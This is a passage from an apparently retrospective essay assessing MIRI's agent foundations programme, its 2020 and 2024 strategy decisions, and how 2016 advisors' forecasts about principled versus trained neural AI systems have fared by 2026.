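Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The institute's Agent Foundations team left that June.

MIRI's leaders made the 2020 decision after trying a particular approach and losing hope in it. In 2024, they were pessimistic about the speed of the whole field, including research unrelated to logic or oracles. A researcher who expected logical induction to lead to a sound design in 30 years, but dangerous AI in ten, could have made the same decision in 2024. That decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the theory could ever produce usable results, though it is good evidence that MIRI didn't expect them soon.

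Scattered work on both results has continued, including Demski's market logic and recent papers by Wyeth, Hutter and their co-authors. All of it is still theoretical, and much of it aims to understand how agents behave rather than to build one.

The condition that worried the 2016 advisors has largely come about, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. Half of the advisors' 20 years remain, and people disagree about whether these systems already count as transformative, but no rival to deep learning is in sight. Dewey had said that much of his remaining confidence in the programme came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017. By his own reasoning, that 10% should now be lower. Soares hoped that basic research would change which kind of AI came first, but it has not.

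One of the anonymous advisors in 2016 expected people to give up on highly principled reasoning, train systems to reason well, and use experiments to determine how reliable they were. This fairly describes current practice. It is also the situation Soares warned about, so the success of trained networks counts against his forecast of what research could change, but much less against his reasons for wanting to change it.
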